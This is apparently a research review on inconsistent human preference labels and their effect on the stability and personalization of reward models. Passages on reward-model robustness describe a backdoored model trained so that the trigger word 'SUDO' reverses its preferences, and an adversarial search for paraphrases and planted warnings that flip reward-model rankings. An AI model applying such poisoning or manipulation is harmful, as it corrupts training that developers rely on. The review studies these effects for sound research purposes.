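None of these retests shows how often one person's preferences form a cycle. In the memory study, for example, each question had only two responses, and a cycle needs at least three.

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for Chinese reward models from human comparisons that could form cycles. For each prompt, they gathered five responses and set five tasks, each comparing three of the responses. An algorithm then searched the combined answers for cycles and merged the responses in each cycle into a tie, repeating this until a consistent ranking remained.

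But different annotators did the five tasks, so a cycle in the combined answers may not appear in any one person's answers. The published totals only loosely limit how common cycles were. Five responses form ten pairs, so the 2,492 prompts have 24,920 pairs, of which 17,600 have a winner in the final benchmark. Cycles can account for at most the remaining 29%, which also includes ordinary ties. Counting cycles within individuals would have required Wen and colleagues to give the same person all five tasks for a prompt, more than once.

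### What predicts a stable answer

People seem to contradict themselves less when they see a bigger difference between the responses. In the memory study, they repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, though the sample was too small to be sure. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found larger average rating gaps on pairs where the ratings and choices agreed. If people were equally consistent on every pair within a group, the memory study's agreement rates would correspond to Bradley-Terry score gaps of 1.70 for strong preferences and 0.88 for slight ones. The first view predicts this pattern, but the third can also explain it, since a person whose criteria conflict may also find the choice close.

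The kind of content may also affect how consistently people rate responses, but the 44 cases reported by Ghafouri and colleagues don't show whether it does. They classified all the inconsistent ratings of generic content as non-attitudes and most of those of value-laden content as constructed preferences. This split largely follows from their definitions, which use the content to tell the two categories apart. Testing whether content affects consistency would require the rate of inconsistency for each kind, including the exchanges that people rated consistently.

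Comparisons may also be harder when the two options fail in different ways. The researchers in the image study first asked community representatives to compare pairs of images. One image might make a disabled person look childlike while another left out the disability altogether, and the representatives couldn't consistently say which was worse, so the researchers switched to rating one image at a time. Direct comparison is the usual method for training reward models, but it isn't always more consistent than rating each option separately.

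Knowing who the annotator is seems to help less. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that contradictions persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and answered consistently on unambiguous items. Developers therefore can't expect to remove most self-conflict by screening out a recognizable group of careless annotators. Asking how strong each preference is may be more useful. Many annotation forms already include this question, but developers usually discard the answers before training.

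## Whether contradictory labels make reward models unstable

Participants in the memory study failed to repeat about a third of their choices after three days. A reward model trained on such choices might be unstable, but researchers use that word for at least four different problems.

A reward model trained on contradictory labels may have low accuracy, because no model can fully predict a person who wavers. Low accuracy alone isn't instability, since with enough labels, every training run could still arrive at the same correct ranking. But the ranking may change when developers retrain the model, either on fresh labels from the same people or on the same labels with another random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. The model may also reverse its ranking when someone rewords the responses without changing their meaning, and the language model that developers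 train on its scores may turn out differently. Contradictory labels lower the accuracy ceiling by definition, but researchers need experiments to find out whether they cause the other three problems.

### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

Suppose a person prefers A to B 60% of the time. Each choice of A raises the fitted score gap between A and B, and each choice of B lowers it. At a gap of zero, the two effects are equally strong, because the slope of the loss is −1/2 for a choice of A and +1/2 for a choice of B. The sign of the fitted gap therefore depends on which label is more common in the sample. A single label gives the wrong order 40% of the time, and the majority of five labels is wrong 32% of the time. If developers retrain on five new labels in place of the old ones, the old and new models will rank the pair differently 43% of the time. For a person who prefers A 90% of the time,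 the two models will differ only 1.7% of the time.

This overstates the problem for a real reward model, which doesn't fit each pair separately. If the model treats 101 similar pairs alike and has one label for each, the majority label is wrong only about 2% of the time. The ranking of close pairs is unstable mainly when the training data contain few similar pairs. If the person's preferences form a cycle, the ranking also depends on how often each pair appears, even with unlimited data. Mistakes on close pairs also matter least, because the person hardly prefers one response to the other.

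The size of the gap is most fragile at the other extreme. If the person picks A with probability p, the fitted gap is ln( p / (1 − p) ), which changes with p at the rate

1 / ( p(1 − p) ).

The gap changes with p at a rate of 4 when p = 0.5 and about 101 when p = 0.99. Moving p from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while moving it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. If a developer collects 100 labels from someone who picks A 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that exactly one label favours B, which gives a gap of 4.60, and an 18% chance that two do, which gives 3.89. There is also a 37% chance that none do, in which case no finite gap fits best. A is almost certain to rank above B, but the size of the gap varies widely between samples.

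The size of the gap matters because a Bradley-Terry model uses it to predict other pairs. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, imagine a dataset in which people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. Two training runs fit the 99% figure slightly differently, at 99.99% and 98.01%. The first model predicts, by the Bradley-Terry formula, that people choose A over B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, which doesn't follow from its own formula, but the contrast is large either way.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every model based on smooth functions of score differences has this weakness when preferences are close enough to unanimous.

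Contradictory labels reduce this kind of fragility. With a flip rate of 20%, the recorded share preferring one response can't exceed 80%, and at that point the estimated reward gap changes at a rate of only 6.25 per unit change in the share. Self-conflict does make it harder to learn which of two similarly good responses is better, but when labels are perfectly consistent, the size of large reward gaps is poorly determined.

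### Experiments that reverse labels on purpose

Researchers can test how incorrect labels affect training by adding them deliberately. In an early study of this kind, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to label pairs of responses and treated its labels as correct. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained a smaller language model on them with DPO, and measured how often its responses scored higher than those of the same model before preference training. Below a noise rate of 30%, each further 10 points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half the time.

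The worsening losses are what we would expect from random flips, since raising the flip rate from 40% to 45% quadruples the amount of data needed.

Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of error. They reversed labels at random across all pairs, drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula so that most errors fell on close pairs, or added normally distributed errors to the scores before choosing a winner. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm. The Bradley-Terry labels most resemble those of a person who wavers over close calls, so in these tests this kind of self-conflict was no more harmful than the other two kinds of error.

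*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models, too, were fairly robust to randomly flipped labels on several datasets. As more labels were flipped, the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. A model can lose most of its confidence and still rank most pairs correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure of the damage.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two kinds of reward model on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, after swapping up to half of the labels at random. The small model had 86 million parameters and was trained with five seeds, and the larger one had 2 billion and was trained with three. With 30% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed above 61%, and it fell to chance only at 50%. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved with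 16% of labels swapped for the small model and 33% for the larger one.

The best-fitting gap shrinks when labels are less reliable, so a shrinking gap isn't a malfunction. The changes in ranking are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. These figures imply that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, according to the test labels. Some of these changes might have occurred even between two runs on identical labels.

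The test labels also contain errors, which hide part of the loss. If one test label in five is wrong, a measured loss of 0.9 points corresponds to a loss of 1.5 points against people's actual preferences. Wu's baseline, the unaltered training data, already had errors. If 20% of its labels were wrong, flipping 10% of all labels would bring the total to 26%.

To see whether close pairs matter most, Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. The small model ranked 23% of test pairs differently in the first case and 40% in the second, almost as many as when he swapped half of all labels at random. He concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones. But the experiment doesn't imitate a person who wavers over close pairs, because that person would pick each response about half the time. Wu reversed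 every label in the group, which teaches the model the opposite preference. This may explain why his result differs from that of Gao and colleagues, whose errors left most labels on close pairs correct.

Wu also checked whether noisier scores led to worse choices of response. For each of 200 prompts, he generated 64 responses, had a reward model pick the best, and scored the pick with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the reward model's picks were no better than random, even though its own scores for them rose as it had more responses to choose from. The lack of improvement was expected, since such labels carry no information. The rising scores show that developers can't detect the problem from the reward model's own output.

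*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models memorize wrong labels and that training the language model then amplifies the errors. Wu's results only partly fit this. Confident wrong predictions did not become more common as he swapped more labels, but his models saw each comparison only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize. The small model did rely more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped.

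A simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bears more directly on retraining. Because the researchers knew the true scores, they could measure regret, the loss from choosing responses by the fitted scores instead of the true ones. As they made the labels more ambiguous, average regret rose and results varied more across repeated runs. Contradictory labels can therefore make training less repeatable, at least for small networks with invented scores.

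The effect also depends on the task and the kind of error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on the benchmark RewardBench without added noise and between 0.808 and 0.846 when the researchers shifted its training labels systematically. Random noise lowered the score more, to 0.532 when all labels were random. Accuracy on safety questions stayed at 0.743 or above unless all labels were random, while accuracy on difficult chat and reasoning questions fell more.

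None of these experiments measured whether people contradicted themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also flips labels at random and describes the flips as a stand-in for annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". An experiment with random flips can't separate these three things.

Wu connects his label swaps to an experiment with people. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses and then had to justify some of their choices. For four pairs, the page asking for reasons presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants failed to point this out in 91% of the 200 cases, an effect known as choice blindness. The result suggests that many of these preferences were weak, or that people soon forgot their choices. But the 91% doesn't measure how often people would change their choices, because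 Wu didn't ask them to choose again.

### Training on comparisons that divide annotators

Another approach is to sort real comparisons by how much people disagreed about them. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from a dataset of Reddit summaries. The sets contained the comparisons with the highest agreement between annotators, those with the lowest, a range of agreement levels, and a random sample. The low-agreement set produced the least accurate reward model, and a language model trained on its scores wrote the worst summaries. The set with a range of agreement levels did best on both measures, ahead of the high-agreement set.

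Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model learns only superficial features from comparisons with an obvious winner, so its training data should include some harder comparisons. That is a reason not to discard every contested comparison. But they don't distinguish annotators who wavered from groups with opposite tastes.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting ties or slight preferences. They examined samples of these disagreements by hand and traced most of them to causes such as length, format and unclear prompts. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

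They then tested how reward models score contested pairs. One model, trained to predict aggregated helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, gave an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called it a tie. Where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34. Training on every individual label didn't remove these large gaps on contested pairs. An evenly split pair should get a gap near zero, but a network also applies what it has learned from other pairs. If most annotators elsewhere favour detailed answers, it may score the detailed answer much higher here too. So the conflict in these labels led to overconfident scores, which is a different problem from scores that change between training runs.

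### Retraining on the same labels

Reward models trained on identical labels can still differ a great deal. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes. At each size, they started from five language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining (the initial training on general text). They then trained each one on the preference data five times, with a different seed each time.

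The 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But when the models picked the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds made different picks more than half the time on both tasks. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed a good deal. Picking the best of many responses is also a severe test, because the top responses may have almost the same score.

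The differences mattered more after further training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models on some of these scores and found that the reward models' rankings of the new responses then matched less closely. Each language model had become tuned to the reward model whose scores it was trained on. Averaging several reward models helped, especially if they came from different pretraining seeds, but it couldn't remove errors they all shared.

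How much reward models differ depends partly on how the difference is measured. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data gave widely varying scores to the same response, with variances from 3 to 14. Some of that variation is harmless, because a model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) instead measures the gap between the accepted and rejected responses. Across ten models, the variance of this gap averaged 2.37 on chat questions and 0.09 on reasoning questions. Preferences about reasoning may be less contradictory because there is usually a right answer. But the two sets of questions differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that contradictory labels contribute to the variation.

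Random seeds also affect the finished language model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models on data that mixed political views in eleven proportions, using five training procedures and repeating every stage with three seeds. The typical standard deviation across seeds in the models' agreement with Democratic positions ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and procedure. Each seed used the same training data, so differences in the labels can't explain the spread.

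### Rewording the responses

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a reward model as unstable when its preference reverses after a change in wording that alters neither the content nor which response people prefer. The researchers tested four reward models on 2,312 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, using only those that each model had initially ranked correctly. In one test, they found the words that most affected the gap between the two responses' scores and had GPT-4o paraphrase them, repeating this up to 15 times until the preference flipped. In another, they added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

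| Reward model | Ranked correctly at first | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by warnings and endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

These rates come from a deliberate search for wording that would fool the model, so ordinary rewording should flip far fewer preferences. Some of the flips caused by the warnings may also be reasonable, since a reader might trust a response less if it says it may be misleading. The less accurate models' preferences were easier to flip. This may be because their score gaps were smaller, but four models are too few to be sure.

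The researchers blame features that help predict preferences in the training data but fail when the wording changes. To find evidence for this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. A simple classifier using these features could tell successful paraphrases from the original comparisons with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% using the network's raw activity. This shows that the altered text produces a distinctive pattern inside the network, but not how the network came to rely on fragile features. The study also didn't vary how contradictory the training labels were.

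Its only evidence about labels comes from Poisoned-Reward-7B, whose creators tampered with 10% of its training examples to teach it to reverse its preferences when the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt. Adding the word flipped 92.5% of the model's correct preferences. But the tampered labels followed a rule that the model could learn, unlike the labels of someone who wavers. The poisoned model's preferences were also the hardest of the four models' to flip by paraphrase.

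Developers can make reward models less sensitive to wording without collecting new preferences. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the responses in RewardBench and found that accuracy dropped sharply and the ranking of the best reward models changed. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), reWordBench uses 28 kinds of alteration, and some, such as converting text to speech and back, may not fully preserve meaning. *reWordBench* also found that training a model to handle paraphrases better made it more robust to other alterations. This suggests that much of the sensitivity comes from what the network has learned about wording rather than from contradictions in people's choices.

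### How much of the instability comes from self-conflict

None of these studies measured how much of a reward model's instability comes from people contradicting themselves. The seed experiments kept the labels fixed, the rewording experiments changed the text, and the studies of annotator agreement compared different people. In the noise experiments, researchers or their programs changed the labels.

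Self-conflict probably contributes to instability. If the participants in the memory study wavered equally on every pair, their reversals would amount to a flip rate of 20%. The noise experiments suggest that this rate would shrink score gaps, change some rankings and moderately reduce the language model's quality, but not cause a collapse. This estimate assumes random reversals. A lasting habit, such as always choosing the longer response, could do more harm.

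In a direct test, annotators would judge a whole training set twice. Researchers would train several reward models on each round of answers, with different seeds, and count how often pairs of models rank test responses differently. Suppose two models disagree on 15% of test pairs when trained on the same round, and on 20% when trained on different rounds. The extra 5 points would come from people changing their answers. Training more models on other annotators' answers to the same comparisons would show how much disagreement between people adds.

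Such a study needn't be very large, since Gooding and Mansoor found clear differences with 2,000 comparisons per training set.

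## Whether reward models fitted to individuals predict them better

On the second view, a reward model given the identity of the person judging should predict that person's choices better than a pooled model does. Dong and colleagues tested this by comparing eight methods on three datasets, and their results differed greatly between simulated users and human annotators.

### Eight methods on three datasets

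Two of the eight methods make the same predictions for every user. One is an existing reward model with no further training, and the other is a pooled model trained on everyone's comparisons. The remaining six are a separate model for each user, a user label in front of the prompt, the user embeddings of Li and colleagues, variational preference learning, group preference optimization, and retrieval, which gives a language model three of the user's past comparisons before it predicts the next one.

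The human data come from the five annotators who made the most comparisons of Reddit summaries. The other two datasets, PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, use simulated users. Each P-SOUPS user has a fixed preference about expertise, informativeness and style, and the designers chose these preferences to conflict with each other.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6 simulated users | 8 simulated users | 5 human annotators |
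| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% depart from the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Each judge's agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Self-consistency | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Accuracy, pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Accuracy, separate models | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Accuracy, user embeddings | 86% | 88% | 68% |

These accuracies are for the largest training sets. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model does no better than chance because the users' opposite choices cancel out, and user embeddings raise accuracy by 37 points. They raise it by 14 points on PersonalLLM and by four on the Reddit summaries, where separate models do slightly worse than the pooled one. The existing reward model scores 65% on the Reddit summaries without further training, higher than every method except user embeddings.

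Dong and colleagues say that all the methods except retrieval performed comparably on the Reddit data. The four-point gain is probably too large to be random variation between training runs, since Eisenstein and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds on Reddit summaries. But five of the six personalization methods did not beat the pooled model.

Telling a model who the user is often didn't improve its predictions, even with simulated users. Putting a user label in front of the prompt gave 72% accuracy on PersonalLLM and 50% on P-SOUPS, about the same as pooling users' data. Retrieval stayed close to 50% on every dataset, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of a 7-billion-parameter language model.

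### Unusual users, new users and general ability

One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, so reversing all its predictions would have been right 65% of the time. A separate model for this user reached 71%, but user embeddings reached 57%. For the other seven users, embeddings averaged 88% and separate models 82%. Sharing information across users therefore helped the typical users and hurt the one who differed most from them. Group preference optimization did best for the unusual user, at 81%, but scored below 50% for two of the others.

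Dong and colleagues also tested how well the methods adapt to new PersonalLLM users who provide 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. Group preference optimization scored 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, as good as separate models trained on the full data. The pooled model scored 74%. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's comparisons gave 71% to 73%. But these users never contradict themselves. If 20% of their choices were flipped at random, 30 comparisons of close pairs would carry about as much information as 11 comparisons with no flips.

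The researchers warn of a "personalization tax", meaning that fitting a model to one person's tastes can damage its general abilities. They measured this by testing an existing reward model on RewardBench before and after fine-tuning it.

| Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Pooled, PersonalLLM | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Separate, PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 94% |
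| Pooled, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Pooled, Reddit | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| Separate, Reddit | 93% | 84% | 97% |

The pooled models lost more than the separate ones in every comparison. So the losses come from fine-tuning on these datasets, and fitting a model to each person reduced them in this experiment. The name "personalization tax" is misleading because it attributes the losses to personalization. The pooled models may have lost more because contradictory labels from different users changed them in ways that didn't help them predict anyone's preferences, though Dong and colleagues didn't test this.

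### The room for personalization

Dong and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the room for personalization, their term for the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of individual users. That consistency limits how well any model can predict a user's preferences. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model is 49% accurate and users are 100% consistent, so the gap is 51 points, and user embeddings raise accuracy by 37 points. On PersonalLLM, the gap is 26 points and user embeddings raise accuracy by 14.

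We can't calculate how much personalization could improve accuracy for the Reddit annotators, because nobody knows how consistent they are. A pooled accuracy of 64% would leave 16 points to gain if their accuracy ceiling were 80%, the top of the range from the memory study, but only four if it were 68%, the bottom of that range. With the lower ceiling, user embeddings would already have gained all four points.

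The measure also counts ordinary model error as room for personalization. A model that always predicted the majority choice would match each Reddit annotator 81% to 87% of the time without knowing who was judging. (The majority includes the annotator's own vote, so these figures are somewhat too high.) The actual pooled model matched them 64% of the time. A better pooled model could therefore remove most of the shortfall, which isn't due to differences in taste. Measuring from the best possible pooled prediction would be more informative. That would leave at most 13 to 19 points for personalization in the Reddit data, or slightly more after correcting for the annotator's own vote, and some of that will be self-conflict.

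Both datasets with large gains consist of simulated users who are perfectly consistent. The methods barely differ on the human Reddit dataset, where we don't know how consistent the annotators are. The experiment therefore shows that personalization helps when simulated users disagree with each other, but it doesn't test whether personalization helps when people contradict themselves. The gain on the Reddit data may be small because the annotators disagree little with each other, as Dong and colleagues think, or because they contradict themselves.

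Researchers could learn more by randomly flipping some of the simulated users' choices. The flips would pull each model's measured accuracy towards 50%, just as they pull a recorded share towards 50%. With a flip rate of 20%, accuracy on PersonalLLM would fall from 74% to 64% for the pooled model and from 88% to 73% for user embeddings. The gain would shrink from 14 points to about eight, even if the flips did no harm during training. Shrinking it to the four points seen on the Reddit data would take a flip rate of about 36%. Random flips alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the datasets, and the lower disagreement among the Reddit annotators probably explains some of it.

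More recent tests often have the same gap. For example, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) evaluates personalized reward models on PersonalLLM and two other benchmarks that construct users' preferences from measures of response quality.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real people's questions but not their choices between responses. For each of 2,830 questions, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response to meet the user's personal criteria and one to avoid them. Without information about the user, the best model tested picked the response that met the criteria 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. Given the criteria, Gemini-3-Flash picked it 97.8% to 99.1% of the time.

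Ma and colleagues conclude that models fail because they can't infer what users want, not because the data is noisy. This is true of their benchmark, but it follows from how they built it. Each user has one question and a fixed list of criteria, so no user can contradict themselves. One language model also both wrote the responses and set the upper bound.

Real information about users helped less than the criteria did. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model with and without a profile summarizing the user's history, and tested each in three subject areas. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the profile raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy in 10. A person's criteria can be enough to predict their choice in nearly every comparison, but a model has to infer them from a history that mostly concerns other questions.

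### Removing the user-specific part

Comparing a personalized model with a separately trained pooled model can be misleading, because the two may differ in other ways. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid this problem by building a model whose user-specific part they can switch off. They keep LoRe's weighted sum of shared reward functions but split each user's weights into a common part w and a personal part δ_u:

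r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + δ_u).

Here e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that a fixed reward model uses to represent the prompt and response, and V contains the shared reward functions. Setting δ_u to zero for everyone gives all users the same score for a given response. The weights can be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes.

Suppose the common weights are 1 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, and one user has a personal weight of −1.5 for detail. If response A is one unit more detailed and response B is one unit warmer, the common part puts A ahead by 0.8. Adding the personal part changes the user's weight for detail to −0.5, which puts B ahead by 0.7. If many users differ like this, switching off the personal part should make many predictions wrong.

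Eldagla and colleagues tested a reward model with a personal component on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from about 15,000 people in five countries. They used 200 English-language users with at least 50 comparisons each and a median of 225. The model reached about 67% accuracy, 3.0 points higher than the reward model it was built on. This improvement came entirely from better scoring shared by all users, since including the personal component lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, or about six of 9,010 held-out comparisons.

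The researchers checked whether their methods might have hidden a real effect. Their training loss penalizes large personal weights, but removing the penalty made no difference. Neither did looking only at the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250. They also fitted personal weights for 60 new users. With five comparisons per user, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the common part alone, and with 50 it was 0.5 points lower.

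On PRISM, with a median of 15 comparisons per user, a score fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a score fitted to someone else.

Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on data with known personal preferences to show that it could find them. They created 60 simulated users with different tastes, many of them opposed. A common score predicted 52% of these users' choices, and personal scores predicted 91%. The researchers also altered PRISM's response data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences about one feature, such as how confident a response sounds. With 15 comparisons per user, personal scores predicted 88% of choices and a common score predicted 57%.

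These controls show that the method can work, but they are easier than real data. The weakest preference planted in PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. If those differences were spread evenly across all 4,096 directions, any one direction would normally account for about 1/64 of their length, so the planted preference was about 32 times as strong as it would be in a typical direction. The method could also use every user's data to find the feature, so it needed each person's 15 comparisons only to tell which side they were on.

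The simulated users were also perfectly consistent, and the researchers discarded every pair on which a user was close to indifferent. So the controls show that the method can recover strong, stable tastes, but they don't show whether it can recover the weaker tastes of someone who often wavers. Planting preferences of several strengths and then flipping some of the labels would test that. Eldagla and colleagues say that their results don't rule out individual preferences that are weaker or take another form. They used only one reward model to represent the responses, and the personal part can only add or subtract fixed directions in that representation.

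The study also bears on the claim that pooled preferences are "unstable to learn". With training stopped early, ten runs with different seeds produced noticeably different common scores. After longer training, their average cosine similarity was 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. Eldagla and colleagues then split 941 users into two halves and fitted a common score to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but the scores they gave correlated at 0.92, and each half's choices could be predicted from the other half's score with accuracy within 0.2 points of that of its own score, so different people's contradictory labels led to nearly the same predictions. This stability may not extend to the fine-tuned networks that diverged in the seed experiments, because a linear model on fixed inputs has less freedom than they do.

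### A formatting error that looked like personalization

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicts preferences more accurately than earlier methods and generalizes better to new users. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found an error in how it prepares the data. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected response as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it.

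Because of this formatting error, a model could identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets. The held-out comparisons had the same error, so testing on them didn't expose it. LoRe's accuracy was about 98% with the error and about 59% without it, no better than the reward model it started from. Its shared reward functions had also collapsed into a single one that detected the formatting. Eldagla and colleagues had to discard their own first set of PRISM data because of the error. They say private correspondence with LoRe's creators suggests that it also explains the higher published figures.

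They also corrected a second error. LoRe can pull its reward functions towards the original reward model's scoring direction, but the code had loaded an unrelated part of the network instead.

Test-retest data could have given reason to suspect a leak. If a model predicts 98% of people's single choices, the accuracy ceiling for those choices must be at least 98%. By the formula for repeated answers, people would then repeat at least 0.98² + 0.02² = 96% of their choices when asked again. In the memory study, they repeated 68%. People may be more consistent on other data, but an accuracy that high on subjective choices should prompt a check for leaks.

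The correction leaves open whether LoRe can personalize. After both fixes, LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons on Community Alignment but only 61% of held-out ones, so it had mostly memorized its training data. Eldagla and colleagues got better results from nearly the same model by penalizing large weights, but the improvement was again in the common score.

### Other tests with real people

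Several other studies have fitted models to human users, with very different amounts of data. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a language model's responses to users during generation, uses a separate reward model for each PRISM user as one of its baselines. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorts 21 annotators into two clusters and trains one reward model per cluster.

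| Study and data | People | Comparisons per person | Accuracy without the user | Accuracy with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 5 | Thousands | 64% | 62% separate, 68% embeddings |
| Li and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 10 | About 2,300 | 60.3% | 58.6% with the user-specific loss alone |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 | 225 (median) | 67% | 67% |
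| *EXACT*, PRISM | Not stated | About 20 | Not stated | 50% to 59%, depending on the base model |
| *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* | 21 | Not stated | 52.1% | 53.2% and 52.7% |

The clearest gains come from user embeddings on the Reddit summaries, where each person made thousands of comparisons and the model also learned from everyone else's. Li and colleagues' personalized model likewise beat their pooled model only after they added a loss that ignores the user. A separate model trained on about 20 comparisons does little better than guessing. The cluster models' advantage of about one point is weak evidence, because all three models are close to chance and each was right about a different group of people.

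*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims consistent improvements over other methods. The method learns starting parameters that can be adapted to a new user with few comparisons. Training gives extra weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly, so that it doesn't neglect unusual tastes. But people who often contradict themselves are also hard to predict, so the method could give extra weight to the noisiest users, whereas the reliability-weighted training described earlier gives them less.

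Some researchers report that personalizing a language model improves its responses. On PRISM, Li and colleagues' personalized version of DPO won 65% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and won overall for 51 of 70 users. In a test on 20 users, it won 51% of comparisons. PRISM's participants weren't available to judge the new responses, though. As Bose and colleagues point out, researchers working with existing datasets usually have to use a language model to judge which response the user would prefer.

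*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) shows why that substitution matters. Five language models wrote responses with and without facts about 50 real users, taken from the users' past conversations. Human annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses as no better than the generic ones. Language-model judges gave higher ratings than people did, and several rewarded a response merely for mentioning a fact about the user. The annotators were judging on other people's behalf, but participants in the memory study, who judged for themselves, didn't clearly prefer personalized responses either.

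Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these human ratings, and their predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3. Disagreement between annotators explains part of this, since their ratings correlated with each other at 0.325. If the models were predicting the average of three annotators, the reliability of that average would be

3 × 0.325 / (1 + 2 × 0.325) = 0.59,

and a perfect predictor of what the annotators had in common could reach √0.59, or 0.77. The models fell well short of that. But the study can't show whether a model fitted to each annotator would do better, because it pooled their ratings.

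Which users and comparisons a study keeps also affects what a gain means. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses real users from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The researchers kept users with at least five comparisons, then questions that a language model rated suitable for personalization, then pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. This left 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users. Such filtering makes sense for comparing methods, but a gain on these pairs is weak evidence of a gain in ordinary use. Pairs on which the judges disagreed may also include many close calls, on which users themselves would waver.

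### Explaining a missing gain

People may differ less than the case for personalization assumes. This fits the Reddit annotators, who mostly agreed with the majority. It is harder to check on PRISM because the dataset's design prevents users from overlapping on the same prompts, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* notes. The researchers added synthetic annotations to get around this, so their PRISM results don't rest on human annotations alone.

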